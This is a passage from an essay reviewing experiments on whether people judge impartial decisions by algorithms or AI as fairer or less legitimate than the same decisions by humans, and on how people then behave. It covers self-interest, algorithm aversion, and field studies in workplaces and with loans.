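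Once participants saw the decisions, they rated the human ones about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for what each person received and whether the decision was consistent. Receiving fewer tokens had a larger effect, lowering fairness ratings by 0.9 points, and an inconsistent decision lowered them by almost 1.4, whoever made it.

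Chugunova and Luhan's figures suggest that a more consistent algorithm would not overcome the drop in satisfaction, although the researchers expect that it probably would. An inconsistent decision lowered satisfaction by 0.78 points, and the algorithm made such decisions 10 percentage points more often than humans did, so closing that difference would recover about 0.08 points on average. The quarter-point gap would remain, because it was estimated after allowing for inconsistency.

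### People who expect impartiality to help them

People who expect a human to be biased against them have good reason to welcome an impartial decision, because it removes their handicap as it takes away another group's advantage. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, tested this with 76 women and 42 men in the United States who were out of work. Each participant chose whether a human or an algorithm should assess their chances of finding a job within six months, and expected a 50-cent bonus if they came out ahead of another participant. Among the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the human was a man, and 39% chose it when the human was a woman.

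The researchers repeated the test with 164 women and 226 men who imagined applying for their dream job. This time 46% of the women chose the algorithm over a man and 25% over a woman, so most women preferred the human in both cases.

This second result is less reliable than it appears. In the researchers' planned sample, the difference among women was smaller (44% against 31%) and could easily have been chance, so they recruited 200 more people. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. The researchers disclosed the addition, and the difference in the original sample was clear if they included people who had failed one of two comprehension checks. The effect is believable because the first experiment found a difference in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

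Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human was of the other sex, by about 10 points in both experiments, though those differences could be due to chance. A woman who picks the algorithm over a man but not over a woman may be avoiding a man's bias against her or hoping for a woman's bias in her favour. A third experiment, with 288 women and 311 men, supports the first explanation, because the women's preference seemed to depend on thinking the algorithm more objective than a man. They might be wrong about that, since Pethig and Kroenung note that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

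Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, found something similar for race. In December 2019, 116 Black and 278 white Americans read a mock news story about a local government that could either post police officers at a problem intersection or install a red-light camera. A photograph showed either two Black officers or two white ones. According to *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, Université Laval's French summary of the research, 69% of Black participants rated the camera as fairer than the officers when the officers were white, compared with 45% when they were Black. The shares who preferred the camera were 59% and 43%, respectively. The officers' race made no significant difference to white participants.

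However, a camera also spares drivers an encounter with the police, besides applying a rule impartially. Among Black participants, 36% of those who saw white officers put the likelihood of a search among their main concerns, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. Some may have chosen the camera more for safety than for fairness.

Software was less attractive in a setting that didn't involve police. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022) asked 970 US adults in October 2020 to imagine applying for welfare and to choose between pairs of reviewers for their application. The reviewers varied in race, gender and training, and some were algorithms. On average, participants were 10 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm. Participants from racial minorities had no clear preference between an algorithm and an official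 of another race, which suggests they didn't see the algorithm as protection from such an official.

The table shows how often people chose the algorithm or camera in the other experiments, depending on the human they would otherwise have faced.

| Who chose, and what they knew about the human | Human likely to be on their side | Human likely to be against them | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined applicants, told of the bias | 37% | 81% | 44 |
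| Imagined job-seekers of high or low status | 19% | 41% | 22 |
| Unemployed women, human's gender | 39% | 66% | 27 |
| Women imagining a dream job, human's gender | 25% | 46% | 21 |
| Black Americans, officers' race | 43% | 59% | 16 |
| Students, human's taste in paintings | 63.4% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The share of people choosing the machine varies widely within each column, depending on how the researchers described the alternatives, so a headline such as "most people prefer AI" or "most people prefer humans" means little. The effect of expecting favour or disfavour is steadier. Where people had a serious reason to expect either, it shifted the choice by 16 to 44 percentage points.

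### Once the result is in

Someone who is denied a promotion can suspect that the manager disliked her, but she has less reason to suspect software of personal dislike. *For me or against me?*, by the management researchers Jungmin Choi and Melody Chao, reports six experiments with 2,794 participants, who thought unfavourable decisions were fairer when an AI made them than when a human did.

Chao and Choi described the experiments for a general audience in 2026. Participants imagined that a colleague had taken credit for their work, or that they had unintentionally caused an accident, with a bonus or promotion at stake. A manager or an AI then decided for or against them. Participants who won thought the decision was fair regardless of who made it. Those who lost were more willing to accept the decision and stay engaged in later tasks when the AI had decided. The researchers attribute this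 to a belief that AI is unemotional, and the difference shrank when they reminded participants that AI can be biased too. They worry that employees will accept bad decisions too easily, and they consider this a greater risk than rebellion.

These participants had lost a dispute, not an advantage that came with belonging to a group. The difference matters because someone who wanted a fair hearing may be glad that no emotions were involved, while someone who had counted on the manager's sympathy has lost what would have helped her.

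Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, studied a situation closer to the favoured applicant's. In three experiments, 1,880 Americans judged decisions about money, made by humans or AI systems, that helped them, harmed them or left them unaffected. In the first two, participants thought an unfair decision-maker was fairer and more moral when the decision benefited them than when it benefited someone else. In the third, they gave better ratings to a decision-maker who was unfair in their favour than to one who was fair at their expense. The favoured applicant faces a similar choice, and the results show that people can call favouritism fair when they gain from it.

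Self-interest affected judgements of AI in the same way, but less strongly. Miazek and Bocian link the difference to participants thinking AI had less of a mind and liking it less. People warm to someone who does them a favour and then judge that person kindly, but they may warm less to software.

Self-interest can affect people's judgments of a decision less when an AI makes it, in two ways. People might give an AI less credit than a human for a favourable decision, or blame it less for an unfavourable one. Only less blame would help an impartial AI that has just taken away someone's advantage. Chao and Choi's results favour that explanation, since their participants gave humans and AI equal credit for good news and judged them differently only for bad news.

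People still blame software, though. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) had teams complete a task, after which a human or AI manager gave one member an extra award. Participants had no strong preference between managers beforehand. Afterwards, winners rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, while those who missed out rated theirs less favourably. Those who missed out rated AI managers presented as female especially poorly, although, as Trinity College Dublin points out, the decision was identical. Giving software a gender can evidently lead people to judge it with some of the prejudice they direct at human managers.

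Most of these participants judged imaginary decisions or small bonuses. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied an allocation that affected students' actual coursework. Starting in 2023, they ran a four-semester experiment with 329 students in 39 courses at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Germany. Students ranked their preferred topics, and the same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. In some courses, the lecturer said that an AI had assigned the topics. In others, the lecturer claimed to have done it personally and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable.

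The label had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. Average fairness ratings were between 3.66 and 3.79 on a five-point scale in every version of the experiment, including those in which the lecturer assured students that the process was fair. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. The data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one, and about eleven times as likely if its effect was the same for students with good and bad outcomes as if it differed. The second result goes against what Choi and Chao found.

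By contrast, how favourable students found the allocation for them personally was very strongly associated with fairness, trust, satisfaction and outrage. But the researchers did not assign good and bad outcomes at random. They asked students to rate the outcome in the same survey as the fairness questions, so a student who was annoyed with the process for some other reason could have marked down both. The evidence that the label didn't matter is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much the outcome did.

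Unlike the 2022 experiments, the German experiment came close to comparing an impartial human with an impartial AI, because students knew that both the lecturer and the AI would go by their stated preferences. It therefore isolates the loss of legitimacy that comes from using a machine, which was about zero in this setting. The stakes were low, though, since the worst outcome was getting the least popular topic. Esch and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker might matter when outcomes are very unfavourable.

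### Losses that exist only in the mind

When there are only 20 places to share, the favoured group loses some of them under an impartial decision. But in nine studies with 4,197 participants from advantaged groups, Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022, *If you rise, I fall*) found that participants also expected more equality to reduce their own group's chances when it would not.

In the first study, 594 white Americans read about several real inequalities. One was that banks had lent $386.4 billion to white homebuyers in 2018 and $12.6 billion to Latino homebuyers. Some participants read proposals to give the disadvantaged group more, such as an extra $7.3 billion in loans to Latino buyers, and others read proposals to give it less. None of the proposals changed what the participants' own group received. Participants rated each proposal's effect on their own group's chances from −3 (greatly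 harm) to +3 (greatly improve). The average rating was −0.50 when the disadvantaged group would get more and +0.47 when it would get less.

A participant could defend these answers by arguing, for instance, that more buyers with loans means more competition for houses. The researchers ruled out that defence by inventing two teams. They told 496 people that a personality test had put them in the Rattlers, though everybody was a Rattler. In previous weeks the Rattlers had received 126 bonuses and a rival team, the Eagles, had received 79. Some participants considered a proposal to give the Eagles 50 more bonuses and the Rattlers 5 more. The number of participants was fixed, so this proposal could only improve a Rattler's chances, but they rated its effect on those chances at −1.00. Others considered a proposal to take 50 bonuses from the Eagles and 5 from the Rattlers, and rated its effect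 at +0.71.

Participants also voted on the proposals, knowing that the votes would decide how many bonuses the researchers paid out. Only 46% voted for the proposal that would have left both teams better off, and 42% voted for the one that would have left both worse off. The wording may partly explain the second figure, because that proposal awarded bonuses according to which team had received more the week before. A Rattler who skimmed it could reasonably have thought her team would come out ahead, whereas the first proposal was not open to that misreading.

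In a final experiment, 492 new Rattlers voted on whether to give the Eagles 50 more bonuses at no cost to the Rattlers. Of those who saw only this proposal, 66% voted for it, compared with 87% of those who also saw an alternative that took 50 bonuses from the Rattlers. Seeing the alternative hardly changed their belief that the proposal would hurt their chances. People may support an arrangement they wrongly think will hurt them if they can compare it with one that would hurt them more.

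In 2020, Brown and colleagues surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California about Proposition 16, which would have ended the state's ban on affirmative action in public jobs and university admissions. The more a voter thought the measure would harm their group's chances, the more likely they were to oppose it, even after the researchers allowed for political views and prejudice. These voters may have been right about the harm, and the researchers avoid calling their belief a misperception.

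Suppose the admissions office adopted an impartial AI and also raised the number of places from 20 to 28, with 14 for each group. Applicants from the favoured group would keep their old chance of 28%. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that many would still feel they had lost something. Their studies did not include an AI, though, and the proposals mostly gave extra help to one group, whereas an impartial system would ignore groups altogether. Even so, the results make it risky to use complaints about an impartial AI to measure how much anyone has lost.

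### Allies, suspects and a missing experiment

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from what people believed about the human decision-maker. People judged an AI less favourably than a human they expected to favour them, as with the imagined applicants whom the human favoured, and more favourably than a human they suspected of bias, such as a man judging an unemployed woman or a manager settling a dispute. Using an AI made no difference when the alternative was a lecturer who was visibly working from the same list of preferences. Some resistance to machines remains, such as the 10-point preference for welfare officials and the quarter-point lead for human decisions in Hamburg, but it is smaller than most of the effects of expected favour.

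How people judge an impartial decision-maker depends partly on when they are asked. Before a decision, they want whoever will give them the best odds, and a sympathetic human seems promising. Once they have lost, they ask whether someone treated them unfairly, and a machine without feelings is hard to blame. An applicant could therefore oppose the introduction of an impartial AI, yet resent being rejected by it less than being rejected by a person. A survey of rejected applicants might make the loss of legitimacy look smaller than a vote held beforehand would.

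These experiments are much less informative about people who value loyalty for its own sake, because a favoured applicant who chooses the biased human could be acting on principle or on self-interest. The best evidence is indirect. More than a third of the people offered a human biased in their favour chose the impartial AI instead, and onlookers with no stake mostly approve of equal treatment. If many people supported official favouritism on principle, fewer should have chosen the AI or approved of equal treatment.

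None of these research teams gave people a real advantage and then had an impartial human remove it for some and an impartial AI remove it for others. The third experiment by Miazek and Bocian comes closest, but it concerned personal gain, not membership of a favoured group. A fuller version might have 100 students from two rival colleges compete for 20 well-paid places, and repeat the competition with many sets of students. The researchers would randomly decide which college had the advantage, whether a human or an AI made the decision, and whether that decider was partial or impartial. They would ask students to accept or reject the procedure before the results and again afterwards.

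Some sets of students would compete for 28 places, so that students from the favoured college would lose nothing under an impartial decision. If they objected just as strongly then, it would be hard to attribute their objections to the loss of an advantage. The researchers would also have to ask students what they thought their chances were, because a student who still has a 28% chance but believes she has lost it may object as strongly as one who really has.

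## Objections to the machine rather than to its impartiality

An admissions officer who drew 20 names from a hat would be as impartial as a computer that picked 20 at random. If applicants accepted her draw more readily than the computer's, impartiality could not explain the difference. They might think that software reduces people to numbers or looks only at results, or they might want a person to decide. To separate objections to the machine from objections to its impartiality, researchers have to keep the decision the same and change only who makes it.

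### Reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, argued that people distrust personnel algorithms because they expect them to leave out whatever is hard to count. In the first of their five experiments, 199 online participants read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. Some read that managers had chosen the people and others that an algorithm had, in both cases taking into account "a variety of factors". Participants rated the managers' process 4.92 for fairness on a seven-point scale and the algorithm's 4.21, a gap of half a standard deviation. The gap did not differ reliably between promotions and layoffs.

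Participants guessed that the algorithm used more factors than the managers did (7.5 on average, compared with 6.0). They expected both to give similar weight to things like hours worked, but thought the algorithm would give less weight than the managers to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43). The more weight they thought these qualities had received, the fairer they found the decision (a correlation of 0.51).

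That correlation could run the other way, since someone who disliked the algorithm might have marked it down on every question. In the second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by varying the factors. They asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding pay, promotions and layoffs. A human resources team or an algorithm would run it, using either countable factors, such as hours worked and project completion, or qualities such as leadership and potential for growth. Fairness ratings were 0.28 points lower for the countable factors and 0.17 points lower for the algorithm, and neither effect depended on the other.

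So employees also objected to people who judged them by numbers. If the two effects add up, employees would rate an algorithm that assessed leadership about a tenth of a point fairer than a human team that counted hours. That difference is too small to rely on, but it suggests that replacing software with a manager who uses the same numbers would do little to make an employer's decisions seem fairer.

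But giving the algorithm richer information did not close the gap. In the fourth experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded videos explaining their achievements and difficulties. A manager or an algorithm then assessed the videos along with sales figures and other data. The students still rated the algorithm less fair than the manager (3.87 against 4.35) and more likely to "just reduce me to a number".

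In the fifth study, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to a job. Those who read only a brief description rated human and algorithmic evaluation about equally fair. Others also read that the evaluator would consider their accomplishments, ideas, facial expressions and tone of voice. These details made the human evaluator seem fairer but didn't change how fair the algorithm seemed. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt an algorithm can use such information even when it has it. Alternatively, students may have minded software scoring their facial expressions more than they minded a person noticing them.

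Despite their paper's title, Newman and colleagues didn't tell any participants that the algorithm would remove bias. They leave it to future research to test an algorithm presented as ignoring race. Their participants were therefore objecting to algorithms in general, and may not have been thinking about bias. That could explain why gender and ethnicity made no difference to the gap. In another experiment, however, unemployed women often chose an algorithm to avoid being judged by a man.

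### The same predictions from a person and a model

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans predictions of whether ten loan applicants would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had made the same ones. After each prediction, all participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

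Everyone saw four mistakes, each a prediction that a good borrower would default. In the unbiased version, the mistakes affected two men and two women. In the biased version, they affected four women, so the analyst or model predicted that every woman would default and was right about every man.

Participants judged the model's predictions 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst's and were 0.53 standard deviations less willing to see their own bank use the model. The gap appeared only after the first mistake, which fits the 2015 finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same error.

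After a first mistake in the biased version, the model's fairness ratings fell further than the analyst's, by 0.43 standard deviations. In the unbiased version, the difference could have been due to chance. Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish software more for biased errors. This is plausible, but each comparison was between two groups of only about 45 people, and the gap in the biased version may not be reliably larger than the gap in the unbiased one. Complaints of unfairness were also more common in the written comments about the model, appearing in eight of the 34 informative comments, compared with four of 44 about the analyst. Two people who had watched the analyst write off every woman called the analyst fair.

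In the experiment's final questions, participants rated the biased human analyst and the unbiased model about equally, with no difference larger than 0.17 standard deviations. A bank that replaced a sexist analyst with an unbiased model might therefore get no credit for the improvement, though it might not lose any legitimacy either. Real applicants would also know less than these participants, because they see only their own result.

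McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, asked about legitimacy directly. Participants found a moral decision at work less fair, trustworthy and legitimate, and were less willing to accept it, when an algorithm in a leadership role made it than when a human leader did. Describing the human leader as humble made no significant difference. McGuire and De Cremer infer that people prefer human leaders mainly because those leaders are human. That goes further than their data, since they had just under 176 participants for three conditions and humility is only one of the qualities people might want in a leader.

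The label can also change what people do. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, describes a field experiment with sales calls for financial services. Chatbots sold about as much as experienced staff when customers did not know they were talking to a chatbot, but purchases fell by almost 80% when customers learned this beforehand.

### Looking only at results

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, proposed that people assume algorithms always maximise and object to this when a decision has a moral side. In decision research, maximising means choosing an outcome in advance and then doing whatever is expected to produce the most of it. Route-planning software, for example, finds the quickest way to a destination and ignores everything else.

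In the first study, 707 people considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as setting a premium or choosing who receives advertisements. They thought an algorithm more likely than an employee to maximise, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the gap was similar for all seven decisions. In the second, 706 people imagined that their own insurer had started using an algorithm for one of these decisions, and rated how likely they would be to switch insurers. Ratings were highest for deciding which prescribed medicines to cover (3.38 out of 5) and lowest for advertisements (1.81). Nobody in the second study considered a new human decision-maker, so some people may have been reacting to a change in how the insurer handled prescriptions rather than to the algorithm itself.

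The fourth study included that comparison. Its 1,605 participants read that an insurer needed a new way to decide which medicines to cover, and had chosen either a new employee or an algorithm to do it. Half also read that the employee or algorithm would be trained to maximise, by weighing only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurer, on the same scale.

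| Who decides | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |
| Gap | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The gap between the employee and the algorithm was about half as large when both followed the same stated rule, so about half of the objection to the algorithm seems to come from the rule people assume it follows. Dislike of machines may not explain all of the rest. Dietvorst and Bartels point out that participants may have expected a trained employee to go on considering moral rules anyway. Participants may also have suspected that the "outcomes" a health insurer maximises are its profits.

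Maximising is different from being impartial. A lottery for the 20 places is impartial but maximises nothing, while a manager who does whatever most benefits her relatives maximises their benefit but isn't impartial. People could be less willing to accept an impartial AI because they wrongly assume that it ranks everybody by some measure of benefit.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) came closer to separating reactions to the machine from reactions to its impartiality. In its second study, 1,030 people in the UK read moral dilemmas followed by advice from either human or AI advisers. In one dilemma, an engineer has to choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and keeping her mother company after an operation. In another, a father can give money to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's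 school. The adviser recommended either the greater good or helping the person with the closer connection to the one deciding.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human whichever advice it gave. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was impartial, but impartial advice did not detectably widen the gap in trust between the AI and the human. Participants seem to have trusted impartial advisers less mostly because they disagreed with the advice, since 67% of their own answers favoured the person closer to home and only 22% the greater good. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, they found no remaining effect of impartial advice, although two of the figures they print for this result contradict each other.

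Other dilemmas in the same study involved harming one person to save several, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. Advisers who recommended the harm lost trust even after the researchers adjusted for agreement, and this time the humans lost more than the AIs. Participants were also less surprised to get such advice from an AI. In a later study, 377 people saw the answers of four advisers without knowing which were human. The adviser who always recommended the sacrifice was picked as most likely to be an AI by 48.5% of them, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

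But expecting AI to think this way cannot be the only reason people distrust it. Advising Janet to stay with her mother would be the opposite of what people expect from a machine, yet participants still trusted AI advisers less than human ones when they gave this kind of advice. They may have worried about the next piece of advice. People who agreed with an AI were less confident that they would agree with it again than people who agreed with a human, as though the AI had been right by luck.

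### How large the penalty is, and when it disappears

The table compares experiments in which a human and a machine followed the same process or made the same predictions. The last column gives the human's lead in standard deviations. The insurer's figure is calculated from the averages above and measures how likely people were to leave, not how fair they thought the decision was.

| What people judged | Source | Human's lead |
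|---|---|---|
| Promotions and layoffs at an unnamed company | Newman and colleagues | 0.50 |
| Performance reviews with videos | Newman and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Cover for medicines, both trained to maximise | Dietvorst and Bartels | 0.37 |
| Loan predictions | Mok and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Personnel decisions at their own university | Newman and colleagues | 0.11 |
| Coursework topics at a German university | Esch and colleagues | about 0 |

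The two smallest gaps come from people judging an institution they belonged to. Perhaps they trusted it to use software sensibly, whereas people who read about an unnamed company knew only that it used an "algorithm". Students preparing for a video interview were an exception. They had something at stake but still preferred the human by half a standard deviation once they read how the evaluation worked.

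In some settings people prefer the machine. Chugunova and Sele found that people accept automated advice, sometimes too readily, but resist handing over the decision. People are also more comfortable with machines in tasks that seem analytical than in social or moral ones. Allocating the 20 places could seem analytical if it means adding up exam marks, or more like a moral question if it means deciding who deserves a chance. Chugunova and Sele's review predates today's language models, but more recent summaries also describe mixed reactions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports both aversion and appreciation, depending on the context, with aversion often stronger among experts in the field.

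People can also value a machine because it seems neutral. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people thought algorithmic decisions were less driven by self-interest or bad intentions than human ones. It also cites a study in which participants saw medical AI as impartial even when it reproduced biases in its training data. The paper describes this trust as dangerous because an AI's confident, encyclopedic tone can make one side of a moral dispute sound like a consensus.

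Experiments with language models also suggest that people want neutrality, at least in politics. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the models' answers. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had read that it was biased against their party.

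People unsurprisingly discount an opponent, so a stronger test of whether they value neutrality would tell some of them that ChatGPT was biased in their favour. Giving political information also differs from allocating scarce places, because a neutral answer takes nothing away from the person who asked. Still, these results make it hard to argue that people dislike impartiality more when it comes from a machine.

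### "Too impartial" or "does not see my case"

An applicant who complains that the computer treats everyone the same might mean that it ignores her group membership, which used to improve her chances. Or she might mean that it didn't consider that her marks were poor last year because she was nursing a parent. An impartial system could address the second complaint by taking every applicant's caring duties into account, but it could not address the first and remain impartial.

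Several findings suggest that the second complaint is common. The university employees objected to countable factors no matter who used them, and participants in the promotions experiment found decisions fairer when they thought personal qualities had counted. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Longoni and colleagues traced resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that the AI will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists remedies that researchers have developed, including presenting an algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics.

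But other findings show that people object to more than an AI's impartiality. The students still preferred a manager when the algorithm would assess each employee's own explanation. Mok and colleagues gave participants the same facts about every borrower and the same predictions, and participants still judged the model less favourably than a person. People also trusted an AI adviser less than a human one when both had put Janet's mother first.

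None of these researchers asked people who had called a decision "too impartial" what they meant by it. They could find out by offering rejected applicants a review that considered everybody's circumstances but kept each group's overall success rate at 20%. Applicants who accepted probably wanted someone to look at their case. Those who refused might want their group's advantage back, or might object to any machine, so the researchers would need to offer some of them the same review by a person. Applicants who refused that too were not objecting mainly to the machine.

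### From scoring tools to language models

Most of these experiments described a scoring tool or just "an algorithm". The students who doubted in 2020 that software could make sense of a video had good reason to, and Newman and colleagues acknowledged that algorithms might become able to weigh a whole case. A current language model can ask an applicant why her marks fell and discuss the answer. People who have had such conversations may be less likely to expect software to reduce them to a number.

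Two experiments with ChatGPT suggest that people take account of a language model's output. In the political study, ChatGPT could change a belief that people held. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, who showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether to push someone off a footbridge to save others. The advice influenced their judgement equally whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. But people can follow advice without trusting the adviser, and the model did not decide anything about the person it advised in either experiment.

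The other objections may last longer. More articulate software will not change the mind of someone who thinks that only a person should make moral decisions. In a study published two years after that experiment, Myers and Everett's participants still trusted AI advisers less than human ones, although they read short written recommendations and could not reply. People may also keep assuming that AI considers only results, unless they see it do otherwise.

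An interview with a language model could bring out relevant information that applicants would keep from a human interviewer. Chugunova and Sele report that people disclosed uncomfortable information, including violence by a partner, more readily to a machine than to a person. An applicant might tell a language model about a family crisis that she would hide from an admissions officer. But she might also mention her church, her school or her country of birth, and the designers would have to make sure that the model considered the family crisis and ignored the rest.

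## What people do when they think a decision is unfair

A low fairness rating harms an employer when people act on it by slowing down, not applying, appealing, finding a way round the rule or getting it scrapped. Tyler's account of procedural justice predicts that people comply more willingly with procedures they think are fair, and older research suggests that some will give up money to resist unfair ones. *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Players reject unfair offers even though they lose money by doing so. The paper also cites a 2008 study of workers who sabotaged customers after unfair treatment, even when it cost them pay.

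### Work lists from a person or a computer

In 2019, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba let researchers change how one of its warehouses assigned work. Pickers there collect ordered goods from the shelves, and they used to take printed lists of about 20 items from a pile on a table. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in which half the pickers scanned a bar code to get each list, as if a computer had assigned it, and the other half got theirs from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so neither had easier work. The sample was 50 hourly workers, who received nearly 4,500 lists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*.

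Workers rated the computer's assignments fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, and those who got their lists from it picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The 15.6% figure adjusts for differences in workload, time of day and individual workers. The gap lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers had similar results. Workers who said they were most sensitive to fairness gained the most, which suggests that perceived fairness contributed. In Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gains to the workers' belief in the procedure, since the lists themselves were no fairer.

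With only about 25 workers in each group, the true gap in fairness could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, if each worker counts once. The replication makes a fluke unlikely, but neither group kept the old pile of lists, so scanning a bar code and getting a list from a person were both new. Pickers may have started to suspect favouritism only when a person began handing out the lists. The difference in speed may therefore have arisen because the person slowed pickers down, not because the computer sped them up.

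Either way, the pickers reacted to who seemed to be assigning the work, because the two groups' lists were equally impartial. In this warehouse, using a machine raised acceptance. But none of the pickers lost an advantage. A picker used to getting light lists from a friendly manager might have worked more slowly when the computer assigned the work.

Disclosure had the opposite effect in another workplace. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, ran a field experiment on feedback about employees' performance. AI-generated feedback raised productivity, but telling employees that the feedback came from an AI lowered productivity. Perhaps people are warier of software that assesses them than of software that gives them a pick list.

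Steady effort doesn't prove that people are being treated well, either. An employer who looked only at output would see no problem with the result reported in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), though the workers might have had good reason to complain. Chao and Choi had the same worry about employees who accept an AI's bad decisions too easily.

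### One turn in ten

Claure and colleagues paired 232 online workers in the United States to play Tetris, a game in which players try to stack falling blocks without leaving gaps. Only one partner could place each block, and an "allocator" decided whose turn it was. The researchers told some pairs that the allocator was another worker and others that it was an algorithm, although it was always an algorithm. The allocator gave each player half the turns in some pairs, and in the rest it gave one player 90% and the other 10%, for no stated reason.

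| Share of turns | Fairness of the split (1 to 5) | Closeness to partner (1 to 7) | Points per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.73 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.57 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 27.8 |

Players who got few turns thought the split was less fair. They also felt more distant from both the allocator and their partner, though the partner had no say in the split. Whether they thought the allocator was a human or an algorithm made no detectable difference to how fair they found the split.

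They also played worse, but resentment is probably not the main reason. Players with half the turns and players with 90% of them gave almost the same fairness ratings, yet the second group scored nearly three times as many points per turn. Practice and the chance to plan several blocks ahead explain that gap better than fairness does, and they could also explain why players with 10% of the turns did worst. Pairs with unequal turns also scored more as teams, averaging 896 points compared with 548 for equal pairs.

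The equal split is the closest thing here to an impartial decision. Players with half the turns rated fairness 0.85 points higher than those with a tenth, and only 0.18 points lower than those with nine tenths. Going by these averages, if an office stopped favouring one group, the people it had disfavoured would be much more pleased than the people it had favoured would be annoyed. But the averages may understate that annoyance, because the players with half the turns had never had more, and people may mind losing an advantage more than never having had it.

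### Staying while it pays

People can also take their business elsewhere. Gemalmaz and Yin studied this in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (2022). In their game, 809 Americans played small-business owners applying to a bank for loans. Each player belonged to a red or blue group and had a high or low credit score. Players could apply up to ten times and could leave at any time after the first round. Each application cost 50 coins, an approved loan paid 100, and 500 coins were worth $1.50.

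The bank's AI treated both groups alike in one version and favoured the red group in the other. Players weren't told the odds of approval, but after each round they saw how applicants from each group had done. An application approved with probability *p* earns 100*p* − 50 coins on average, so applying makes a profit on average only if *p* is above one half.

| | High score: approval | Average gain | Low score: approval | Average gain |
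|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, equal treatment | 70% | +20 | 30% | −20 |
| Red group, favoured | 90% | +40 | 40% | −10 |
| Blue group, disfavoured | 50% | 0 | 20% | −30 |

Players in the disfavoured group applied about 0.7 fewer times than players under equal treatment, and rated the system slightly less fair (by 0.68 points on a scale from 6 to 30). Favoured players seemed to stay a little longer, though that difference could be due to chance. The two effects cancelled out, so on average bias made no difference to how long people stayed.

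Players could have left because their own odds were poor or because the other group's were better. A second experiment, with 636 people, distinguished between these explanations. Everyone was in the red group and had the same odds as under equal treatment, while the blue group's odds were worse, the same or better. People stayed for almost exactly as long in all three versions. When Gemalmaz and Yin combined the two experiments, they found that having better odds than the other group raised fairness ratings by 0.92 points but had no detectable effect on how long people stayed. People's own chance of a loan did affect how long they stayed, with an extra 10 percentage points associated with about 0.4 more applications.

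If that estimate held for the 20 places, a favoured applicant whose chance fell from 28% to 20% would apply about three fewer times out of 100. This small drop would come from her worse odds, whatever she thought of the principle.

Oddly, players in the second experiment rated the system fairest when the other group was doing better than their own. Their comments suggest this was because some had noticed that the bank was approving a lot of loans, including some to people with low scores, and took that as a sign of fairness. An AI could therefore seem fairer just by approving more requests.

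Players could easily leave this game, and a red or blue label has none of the history of race or class. Somebody who needs welfare or a mortgage can't leave as easily, and may stay with a system they despise. A steady number of applicants would then be poor evidence that people accept the system.

### Boston's school timetable

Parents who can't easily leave a school system can still try to change its decisions. In Boston they did so within weeks.

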